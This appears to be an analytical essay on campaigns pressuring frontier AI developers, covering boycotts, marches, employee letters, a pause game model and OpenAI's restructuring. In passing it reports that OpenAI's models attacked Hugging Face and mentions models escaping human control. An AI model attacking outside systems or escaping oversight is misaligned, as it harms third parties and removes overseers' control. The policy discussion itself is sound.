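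Campaigners therefore pressed the supermarkets. Balsiger identifies Iceland Foods, a small frozen food company, as the first to agree. Major supermarkets followed within about a year, as did food manufacturers including Unilever UK, Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes. Farmers had little reason to plant what food companies wouldn't buy. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe how some of the world's largest firms then cut their investment in agriculture, concentrated on a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions.

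In Luders's terms, Monsanto was a resister and the supermarkets were accommodators. By giving way, the supermarkets imposed a cost on Monsanto that protesters could not have imposed themselves. Competition also pushed supermarkets to concede, because a GM-free shop could attract worried customers and each supermarket that changed made the others look worse.

Campaigners also had luck and help from governments. Mad cow disease had made Europeans nervous about food, and opposition to GM crops in Britain rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999. Green parties sat in several governments, and some countries banned crops that the EU had approved. The case is good evidence that retailers were the easiest part of the industry to influence, but weaker evidence that influencing them would have been enough without government action.

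### Where frontier developers are exposed

It is hard to find an AI equivalent of the supermarket, meaning a business that developers need, that the public can hurt, and that would lose little by conceding.

The QuitGPT boycott urged ChatGPT users to cancel their subscriptions, which they can do in a minute. At $20 a month, a developer would lose $60 million in revenue if 250,000 subscribers stayed away for a year. Losing $2 billion would take more than eight million. Profit would fall by less than revenue, since serving customers costs money. Many of those who left would move to another frontier developer, so the industry as a whole could still spend nearly as much on training.

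Business customers are more like supermarkets than individual subscribers are, because they have their own brands to protect and a single contract can be worth thousands of subscriptions. But a bank's customers rarely know which AI model the bank uses, whereas shoppers could ask whether food contained GM ingredients. Businesses also benefit from better models, while supermarkets gained little from GM crops.

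Investors pay for the chips and data centres, so a campaign that frightened them could slow training directly. But most invested because they expected more capable models, so they would strongly oppose a pause. They have more reason to support reforms that make a lawsuit or a disastrous accident less likely. Many have also tolerated years of losses to get better models, so a brief fall in revenue probably worries them less than it would worry a supermarket's owners.

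Campaigns can probably best press a company through its skilled staff. Few people can run frontier training, rivals compete to hire them, and executives have reason to listen to them, as OpenAI's president did over his planned second donation to Leading the Future. However, many employees hold shares that could lose value in a pause, and if the most worried employees resign, the company loses its internal critics.

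Developers also depend on a handful of chip suppliers. Like Monsanto, and unlike supermarkets, these suppliers sell to other businesses, so consumers have little leverage over them. A pause would also cost these suppliers sales.

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 let campaigners put pressure on the company by threatening its share price or by becoming shareholders. Shareholders in a listed American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting, and activist groups buy shares for this purpose. McDonnell and colleagues report that the animal rights group PETA held shares in more than 80 companies in 2010. A company can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, for permission to exclude a proposal, or it can concede before the vote, as Gillette did in 2003 over a proposal about environmental risk.

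Shareholder proposals are a slow route. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2020 rules, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of stock for a year, or less stock for longer, before making a proposal. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading could not make one before November 2027. Protests on the day of an annual meeting bring publicity but have little effect on the votes, so experienced groups tend to start months earlier, while investors are still deciding. Even a popular proposal will fail if the founders hold most of the votes, as they do at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

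### Why a pause is harder to win than a reform

A pause would cost a developer far more than a safety reform would, especially if rivals carried on, because they could take its customers, investors and researchers. Competition made it easier for supermarkets to drop GM food one after another, but it makes a developer more reluctant to pause alone.

In this hypothetical example, two equally advanced developers, A and B, can each pause or continue. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

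| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather pause together than race, perhaps because racing is expensive and dangerous. But whatever B does, A gets a higher payoff by continuing: 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each.

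Campaigners who target only A must threaten it with a loss of more than 2 points to make it stop building while B continues. If they succeed, B's result rises from 2 to 4.

A conditional pause removes the risk of stopping alone, because a developer promises to stop only if the other leading developers verifiably do so too. If both companies keep their word, the choice becomes whether to make the promise:

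| | B promises | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A promises** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A company that promises to pause only if its rival does too loses nothing by promising, and gains if the rival makes the same promise. It therefore gives up far less than it would by pausing unilaterally, which helps explain why the Stop the AI Race marchers asked chief executives for a conditional pause.

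A promise that is easy to make may also achieve little. A company that expects to win the race might value continuing at, say, 3.5, and would then refuse. Agreement is even harder with more companies. If each of six developers had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, all six would agree only about 12% of the time. A chief executive who expects another company to refuse can make the promise without expecting to have to keep it.

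Even a conditional promise has some downside for a company, because it implies that the work may be too dangerous to continue and gives critics a statement to quote back at the company. This may be another reason Google DeepMind ignored the hunger strikers.

The second table also leaves out the possibility of cheating. Suppose both companies have paused and B considers restarting in secret. If A doesn't notice, B gets 4. If A notices quickly, it restarts too and both get 2. With a 30% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.4 to B on average (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2), more than the 3 it gets by keeping to the pause. Cheating is worth less than keeping to the pause only if the chance of detection is above 50%. A fine worth 1 point for getting caught would lower that threshold to a third. Detection also has to be fast, because A gains little from learning a year later that B has a much better model.

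Inspectors would need to know where the large collections of advanced chips are and what the chips are doing. Finding them is easier, because the buildings and power supply that so many chips need are hard to hide. But from outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to records of the chips' work, or tamper-resistant hardware that reports it. Employees could expose cheating if the law protected them. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a more capable model, since better methods can improve a model without a larger training run.

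Developers would find it hard to arrange this among themselves. Competition law in the United States and Europe restricts agreements between rivals to limit production, and few companies would let a competitor inspect their data centres. They would probably need governments to authorise the agreement and an independent body to check it.

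## Direct pressure on developers from protesters, customers and employees

Protesters spent much of 2026 asking developers' chief executives to promise to join an industry-wide pause, since no developer can arrange one alone. Customers and employees mostly asked for less, such as limits on military work or fairer treatment of former staff. They won more often than the protesters did, though mainly on demands that required little of the companies.

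### Stop the AI Race

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, turned to organising marches after his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. His group, Stop the AI Race, officially demands only that the chief executive of every major developer publicly commit to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (group's website, quoted in Financial Express, 2026).

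The group marched in San Francisco three times in 2026. In March it went from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, in July from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on 17 September from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall. Trazzi put the March turnout at nearly 200, Financial Express reported about 400 in July, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* describes only "dozens" in September. These estimates are too rough to show a trend, and the July march was on a Saturday while the September one was on a Thursday. PauseAI was also signing up volunteers unusually fast in September.

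The marchers had little leverage beyond publicity. The companies are not known to have lost revenue or staff because of them, although in September the marchers urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. But their demand seemed easy to grant because it was conditional.

Company leaders have come fairly close to agreeing with calls for a slowdown. In January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a collective pause, he answered, "I think so." Anthropic proposed a joint pause system in June. In July, Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

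None of these statements is the promise the marchers want, which would have to specify what a company would stop and what would count as its rivals stopping. Saying that a joint pause would be good does not commit a company to anything. By July no company had replied to the group directly. The marches also probably did not prompt the leaders' statements. Hassabis spoke two months before the first march, and Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On the ladder of outcomes, the campaign has not got much further than public attention.

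The single demand has also become harder to recognise. Futurism left out the condition about other companies when it reported that the March protesters wanted a complete stop to AI development. In July marchers complained about rents, job losses and environmental damage, and chanted expletives about Altman and Dario Amodei. In September organisers added a demand for a global treaty and asked San Francisco's mayor to declare a local AI emergency. An executive might therefore reasonably doubt that a conditional promise would end the protests, and have less reason to make one.

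Jacob Coxon, one of the protesters at Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, wanted the company to lobby governments for a ban on recursive self-improvement and to work with other developers to bring one about. He said of investors, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest," according to IBTimes UK, although a listing is an obvious time to put pressure on them. A separate group gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York.

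Anthropic had already acknowledged in its prospectus that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision. This wasn't a response to the protest. Companies disclose risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the wording leaves Anthropic free to pursue supervised self-improvement. The listing may even have made the demand harder to win. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worried that public shareholders would press the company to keep its lead.

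### Safety reports at Google DeepMind

In 2025 PauseAI made a much narrower demand, that Google DeepMind publish a safety report whenever it released a model and say which outside bodies had tested it. Google and other developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about how they tested their models for severe risks. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report, and it published a short summary about three weeks later.

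About 60 protesters held a mock trial outside DeepMind's London office in June. In August, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British MPs and peers had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise. The campaigners' leverage came mostly from that promise, because they could accuse the company of dishonesty without persuading anyone that AI might cause extinction. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

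Google published safety documents alongside Gemini 3 Pro that November and named several outside testers. This was close to what PauseAI had asked for and would count as implementation on the ladder. The campaign may have contributed, but Google had other reasons by then. California had passed SB 53, which would soon require a published report with each new frontier model, and Google had signed the EU's code of practice, which also covers safety documentation. Internal messages about the release might show which of these mattered most, but none are public.

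### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began in late January 2026 among dozens of left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, the main trigger was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting President Trump. The activists also objected to US immigration authorities using a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model.

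In Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers said the boycott would end if OpenAI's executives stopped giving to Trump and to technology industry super PACs, and if the company refused to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They said they were not against AI, so their aims differ from those of the groups that want a pause.

The boycott grew after OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Anthropic had just refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so customers could compare two companies that had made opposite choices. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) put OpenAI's contract at $200 million.

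Estimates of the boycott's size vary enormously because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000, in February | People who pledged on the website that they had cancelled or would cancel | Organisers |
| 1.5 million, in early March | Cancellations, shared boycott messages and website registrations | Organisers |
| Four million, by June | Signatures, social media shares and app usage data | Organisers |
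| Over 200,000 | Subscriptions cancelled because of the campaign | Organisers' estimate |
| 295% | One-day rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on 28 February | Sensor Tower, which tracks app use |

The organisers' figures appear in TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, Caswell's (2026) *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, and the Psst.org interview. In its introduction to the interview, Psst.org credits the campaign with mobilising over four million people to cancel their subscriptions, about 20 times the organisers' estimate of cancellations. Psst.org says it has not verified the organisers' estimate either.

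Even if the 200,000 figure is right, the direct loss was small. At $20 a month each, it comes to $48 million a year, about 0.2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Some of those people would have left anyway. One software developer who cancelled over the donation was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding. The organisers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but this can only be an extrapolation because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time.

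*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports a measured 295% rise in US uninstalls of the app that Saturday, to nearly four times the previous day's number. Over the first four days, uninstalls ran at about three times their usual rate. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, though, and most ChatGPT users have never paid for one.

Lee also reports that the number of Americans using ChatGPT's app fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Much of that was probably the usual weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or study. Compared with the previous week, usage was down only 2%, and worldwide it rose on the Monday.

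Some customers did move to a rival. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, and its US downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) dates Claude's steepest growth in paid subscribers to between late January and the end of February, which means that much of this growth came before the Pentagon agreement. It attributes the growth to new products and viral marketing as well as to Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon.

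The gains lasted, with card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) showing about 75% more American consumers paying for Claude in June than in January. But OpenAI still had about five times as many paid consumer accounts as Anthropic in March, according to *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026). The average Claude customer spent $63 that month, compared with $22 for the average OpenAI customer, so a subscriber who switched and then bought a more expensive plan would have increased total spending on frontier AI.

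OpenAI made policy changes within days. On 2 March it added a clause barring the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and announced that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman wrote in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026).

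This was a formal commitment on one of QuitGPT's demands, but OpenAI gave up little by making it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a ban on mass domestic surveillance as something the company already wanted and the Pentagon already accepted. OpenAI kept the contract. The published terms still prohibit a model from independently directing weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, which is weaker than the refusal QuitGPT wanted. Brockman dropped a donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, but he is not known to have promised to stop giving.

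It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed to the surveillance clause. Altman's apology suggests that public reaction mattered, and the uninstalls were a visible part of that reaction. But journalists were attacking the deal during the same three days, and Anthropic's refusal had already made surveillance the central issue.

Large customers might have more leverage than individual subscribers. The organisers say that one person at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an AI contract worth over a million dollars a year. More than 4,000 individual subscribers paying $20 a month would have to cancel to cost OpenAI that much. The organisers report no decision by the university.

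### Google, from Project Maven to Project Nimbus

Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts that 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and that in June the company announced it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. About a dozen employees had resigned over the project. In October Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, though it lacked some of the required security certifications.

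This campaign ranks at the top of the ladder because Google stopped supplying the technology. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, so the campaign changed Google's conduct much more than it changed drone warfare.

Google employees won other disputes around that time. They opposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which the company later abandoned. In November 2018 about 20,000 staff and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which helped to end Google's practice of forcing full-time employees to settle such complaints in private arbitration. But two of the Dragonfly campaigners warned that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

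The campaign against Project Nimbus went differently. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, and that October hundreds of their employees signed an anonymous letter asking them to withdraw. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google's cloud business, and police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 employees within about a day and, according to the campaigners, around 50 in all. It said they had disrupted colleagues' work.

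The contract itself was a large obstacle. Israeli officials said in 2021 that its terms barred the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott. Pi and colleagues treat this as restricting opposition in advance, because the supplier gives up its freedom to concede before anyone has organised against the deal. With Maven, by contrast, Google only had to let a contract expire. Campaigners who object to a deal therefore have a much better chance before the company signs it.

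In April 2026, Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google went ahead anyway. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no veto over operational decisions. The agreement does rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

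A DeepMind engineer who signed the letter said management had mainly responded to staff concerns by asking employees to trust it to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web. Google had also dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, so campaigners could no longer accuse it of breaking that pledge.

The share of employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, who signed fell from about 3.5% in 2018 (3,000 of roughly 85,000) to about 0.3% in 2026 (around 600 of roughly 190,000). But weaker support among employees can't be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon had also become much more willing to punish a company that refused. After Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of government work.

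### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, believing this would cost his family about 85% of its net worth.

Former employees wanted OpenAI to release them from these agreements and let them keep their equity. They had more leverage than a group of their size would normally have. Current staff also held equity and could expect to leave one day, so the story gave them a personal reason to distrust the company. The story also came out just after the heads of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence had resigned.

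Altman said within a day or so that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Less than a week after Piper's article, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual. This counts as implementation on the ladder, and it is one of the clearest employee victories over a frontier developer. The timing and Altman's apology leave little doubt that public pressure caused the change.

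Giving up the clause cost OpenAI no money if Altman was right that the company had never used it, but OpenAI did lose some control over its critics. Belfield had noted in 2020 that such agreements limited what technology workers could say even after leaving. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of frontier developers published a letter asking companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk.

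### Staff letters in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, over 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter criticising the speed of the company's AI expansion. They asked for clean energy for its data centres, a role for ordinary staff in deciding how it uses AI, and no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. Amazon, which had announced about 14,000 job cuts the month before, made no known concession.

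The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* drew much more support from the top of the industry. Its website listed 1,171 employees of frontier companies, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, soon counted 1,224. The Free Beacon's figure of "thousands" looks too high. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and several Anthropic co-founders, including Amodei.

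Unlike the Maven letter, in which employees asked their bosses to act, this one was a joint appeal to Washington by employees and their bosses, including Amodei. The letter explained that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is much the same reason executives give for continuing.

Mowshowitz points out that the letter's signatories wanted mechanisms for a future slowdown and were not calling for one now. He thinks this careful wording is why so many people could sign. It also made the letter easy for employers to support. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

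John Schulman, a signatory who co-founded OpenAI and is now at Thinking Machines, went further, writing that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. This is closer to what Stop the AI Race wants, and employees could press for it inside their own companies.

### Are AI researchers still hard to replace?

Belfield attributed AI workers' many successes by 2019 to scarce talent and a shared culture. He used a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while limiting one's own. Companies struggled to replace AI researchers, who could easily find well-paid work elsewhere. New specialists could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and estimates of the number of such specialists worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000.

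A shared culture made AI researchers willing to use this power together. Many had attended the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and accepted similar ideas about responsibility. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. In 2018, 50 researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, which led it to clarify that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

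Belfield also listed weaknesses, including that few technology workers belonged to unions. He expected universities to train many more specialists, which would weaken workers' position unless demand grew as fast, and he thought a larger workforce might be less united.

Later hiring supports the argument about scarcity, at least for the best-known researchers. In 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The best evidence of what such people can do together is their response when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days.

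That episode is also a warning for campaigners, because the employees used their power to restore a chief executive who was building more capable models. A planned share sale that would have made many of them rich was in doubt, which gave them a financial reason to act. No comparable group has threatened to leave unless its company slows down.

Layoffs have weakened the wider workforce's bargaining power. By July 2026, 228 technology companies had cut more than 120,000 jobs that year, according to figures in Financial Express. Most of the people laid off weren't frontier researchers, but neither were most of the 3,000 who signed the Maven letter. Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters the year after it laid off about 12,000 people, at a time when engineers who lost their jobs would have found it harder than in 2018 to get similar ones.

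Automation could also weaken the researchers' leverage. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. IBTimes UK reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

Whether automation reduces employees' leverage depends on how much the research still requires them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers resign. If AI does none of the research, the company loses about 10% of its output. If AI does 70% of the research without supervision, the company loses only 3%. But if people still have to direct everything the AI systems do, the company again loses about 10%, and its output is much larger. Automation may therefore increase researchers' leverage for a while before reducing it, which gives those who want to use it a reason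 not to wait.

The evidence on shared culture is mixed. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, builds on Belfield's work but notes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened. David Krueger doubted that the listing-day protests would sway Anthropic's employees, some of whom he thought had become too accepting of the company's approach. The July letter shows that many researchers share a worry about the pace of AI, but their employers agreed with the letter, so it doesn't show that the researchers would oppose them over the issue.

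### Which demands were cheap to grant

| Campaign | Demand | Main leverage | Company's response | Highest rung reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | A promise to pause if all others do | Publicity | Support for slowing together, but no promise | Public attention |
| Listing-day protests, 2026 | A ban on recursive self-improvement | Publicity | No known change | Public attention |
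| PauseAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Prompt safety reports and named testers | An earlier promise by Google | Denial, then fuller reporting | Implementation, with an uncertain cause |
| QuitGPT, 2026 | No political donations, surveillance or autonomous weapons | Lost customers and bad press | New limits on surveillance | Formal commitment, on surveillance only |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Leave the project | Staff who might quit | Google didn't renew | Change in what is deployed |
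| Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | Cancel the contract | Staff protest | Dismissals | Public attention |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Free former staff to speak | Press exposure and staff distrust | Release from the agreements | Implementation |
| Google's classified work, 2026 | Refuse the contract | Staff letter | Google signed | Public attention |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI | Senior signatories | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Access, with the demand aimed at the government |

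The concessions fit Luders's prediction that targets give way when they lose little by it. OpenAI gave up a clause that it said it had never used and accepted a limit on surveillance that it said it already supported. Google's safety reports took staff time but didn't stop it from releasing anything. Protesters have made no progress toward a ban on recursive self-improvement, the demand that most clearly threatens a developer's main business, since the leading companies expect automated research to produce their next models.

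Google's military contracts fit this pattern less well. Leaked emails suggested that Maven might eventually bring in $250 million a year, or about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. Pentagon agreements like the one Google signed in 2026 were worth up to $200 million each, or about 0.05% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. If only the contract's value mattered, the 2026 demand should have been easier to win. But refusing would probably have hurt Google more in 2026, because it would have risked a fight with the government and left the work to competitors that had already accepted it.

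Even a demand that is easy to meet can fail. A developer could easily promise a conditional pause, and several leaders say they like the idea, but none has promised one. In the clearest wins, over Maven and the exit agreements, the company risked losing the trust of people it needed. Developers don't depend on the marchers in this way, but they do depend on the researchers who signed the July letter, and those researchers could ask their own chief executives to promise a conditional pause.

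## Reaching a company through public authorities

Campaigners who can't make a company's executives give way can sometimes go to a public body that controls something the company needs, such as a planning permit, approval for a change in its legal structure or a court ruling. This is called indirect targeting, and it is a little like the pressure that GM food campaigners put on supermarkets. The public body has less to lose than the company. A council that turns down a data centre gives up some tax revenue and jobs, while the developer loses its site.

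Public bodies are easier to reach than company boards, but they can act only within their legal powers. A planning board can consider a building's noise and water use, but not whether the models trained inside it might escape human control. Campaigners therefore have to ask for something the authority can lawfully grant, which may be quite different from what they wanted.

An authority under pressure may also look to the company's allies for reassurance. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) cites a study by Hiatt and Park of applications to approve genetically modified plants. The study found that protests against a product made regulators less likely to approve it, but also more attentive to whether powerful companies supported it.

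### Pressing companies to change the government

Kevin Young and Michael Schwartz argue in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* that campaigners can also do the reverse, changing government policy by putting pressure on the companies and institutions that oppose a reform. If those opponents become less able or less willing to fight, politicians can pass the reform more easily. Luders's account of shopkeepers who urged southern cities to settle with civil rights campaigners fits this pattern.

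Young and Schwartz support the argument with five cases in which such pressure contributed to a change in policy. Five selected cases can show that this approach sometimes works, but not how often it does, or how often a targeted company responds by lobbying harder.

The nearest AI example is probably Greg Brockman's planned second donation to Leading the Future, a committee that campaigns against strict AI laws. He dropped it after OpenAI employees objected. The $25 million would have equalled a fifth of what the committee had raised, so the employees kept a fair amount of money out of the campaign. No legislative vote is known to have changed as a result.

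McDonnell and Werner tested the related idea that boycotts weaken a company's position with politicians. They took 203 companies that activists had boycotted between 1990 and 2007 and matched each with a company of similar size and reputation in the same industry. They then compared donations by the companies' political action committees in the quarter before the boycott and the quarter after.

Relative to the matched companies, boycotted companies gave about 1.6% less, and the share of their donations that politicians returned rose by 1.6 percentage points, roughly doubling. On average, a company that usually gave $100,000 a quarter would give about $1,600 less, and politicians would return about $3,100 instead of $1,600. Refunds rose clearly only after boycotts that got more than one newspaper article, and 70% of the boycotts got just one. Part of the gap in refunds arose because refunds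 to the matched companies fell.

These effects are small. McDonnell and Werner expect larger ones when activists object to a company's political spending itself, as QuitGPT did, but only one of the boycotts they studied did so. The bigger problem in applying the result to AI is that the study didn't cover super PACs, whose advertising a candidate can't refund, or executives' personal gifts, and most of the industry's political money goes through these two channels.

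### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit registered in Delaware. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled. It capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable programmes but would no longer control the business.

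The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could go to court to block OpenAI's restructuring, because both states supervise the assets of charities. Even a delay could have reduced OpenAI's funding, since SoftBank had the right to shrink a funding round of up to $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025. Few campaigns have had the chance to influence a decision worth so much to a frontier developer.

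Two overlapping groups of campaigners wrote to the attorneys general with somewhat different aims. A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, concerned mainly with the charity's wealth, wanted Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets and to have their full value moved to a charity independent of the company. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, was mainly about control. It asked both officials to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in charge, since the nonprofit's legal duty was to its mission and not to investors. About ten former OpenAI employees signed the letter, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several law professors.

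On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Companies rarely credit outside pressure so openly, but OpenAI also had a reason to flatter the attorneys general, because it still needed their consent.

The campaigners kept writing because control could mean very little in practice. The terms became final on 28 October 2025, when Jennings stated that she did not object and Bonta signed an agreement with the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also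 agreed that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the corporation's board.

| What campaigners asked for | Result by October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | Mostly granted, through the power to appoint and remove directors |
| The mission comes before profit | Granted for safety and security decisions |
| A nonprofit board independent of the company | Granted in small part |
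| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Refused. The cap ended, and the foundation got about 26% of the shares |
| The charity's assets move to an independent body | Refused |

This was a formal commitment on a matter close to the centre of OpenAI's business, which is more than most of the direct campaigns obtained. Its limits come largely from the law the attorneys general were applying. They could ask whether a charity was protecting its mission and property. Charity law gave them no power to decide how fast OpenAI should train models, and none of the terms requires the company to slow down.

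Elon Musk's lawsuit and bid make it harder to say who deserves credit for keeping the nonprofit in control. He had been suing OpenAI since 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected the bid, but any valuation that gave the nonprofit much less would then have been hard to defend. In March a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring but offered an early trial. Leaving the nonprofit in control weakened one of Musk's main complaints, so OpenAI would have had a reason to do it even if no charity had written to Bonta. Meta, another competitor, had also urged Bonta to stop the plan.

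The campaigns also overlapped. Twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's case, as did Encode. But the attorneys general don't seem to have been following Musk. Bonta declined to join the lawsuit, saying he didn't see how it served the public interest. They weren't simply following the coalition either, since Jennings told the court in December 2024, before most of the campaigners had written, that she was reviewing the plan.

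Most plausibly, the attorneys general's power to object was essential, and the campaigners supplied legal arguments and made it embarrassing to approve the original plan. Musk's lawsuit added a risk that OpenAI wanted to reduce. Public documents don't allow a more precise division of credit, but letters and drafts from the two offices might show which terms came from the campaigners.

### Counting blocked data centres

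Opponents of data centres have used the same route far more often, usually through a council or planning board rather than an attorney general. The published counts of their successes, which look extraordinary, measure different things.

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts data center projects that local opposition has blocked or stalled. Its 2025 count appears in Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), and its figures for the next two quarters are in its own *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service, counts only cancellations. Its 2025 figure appears in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and its 2026 figure is in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in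 2026* (2026). A third firm, Relae, also counts cancellations, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
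| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | Under $130 billion |
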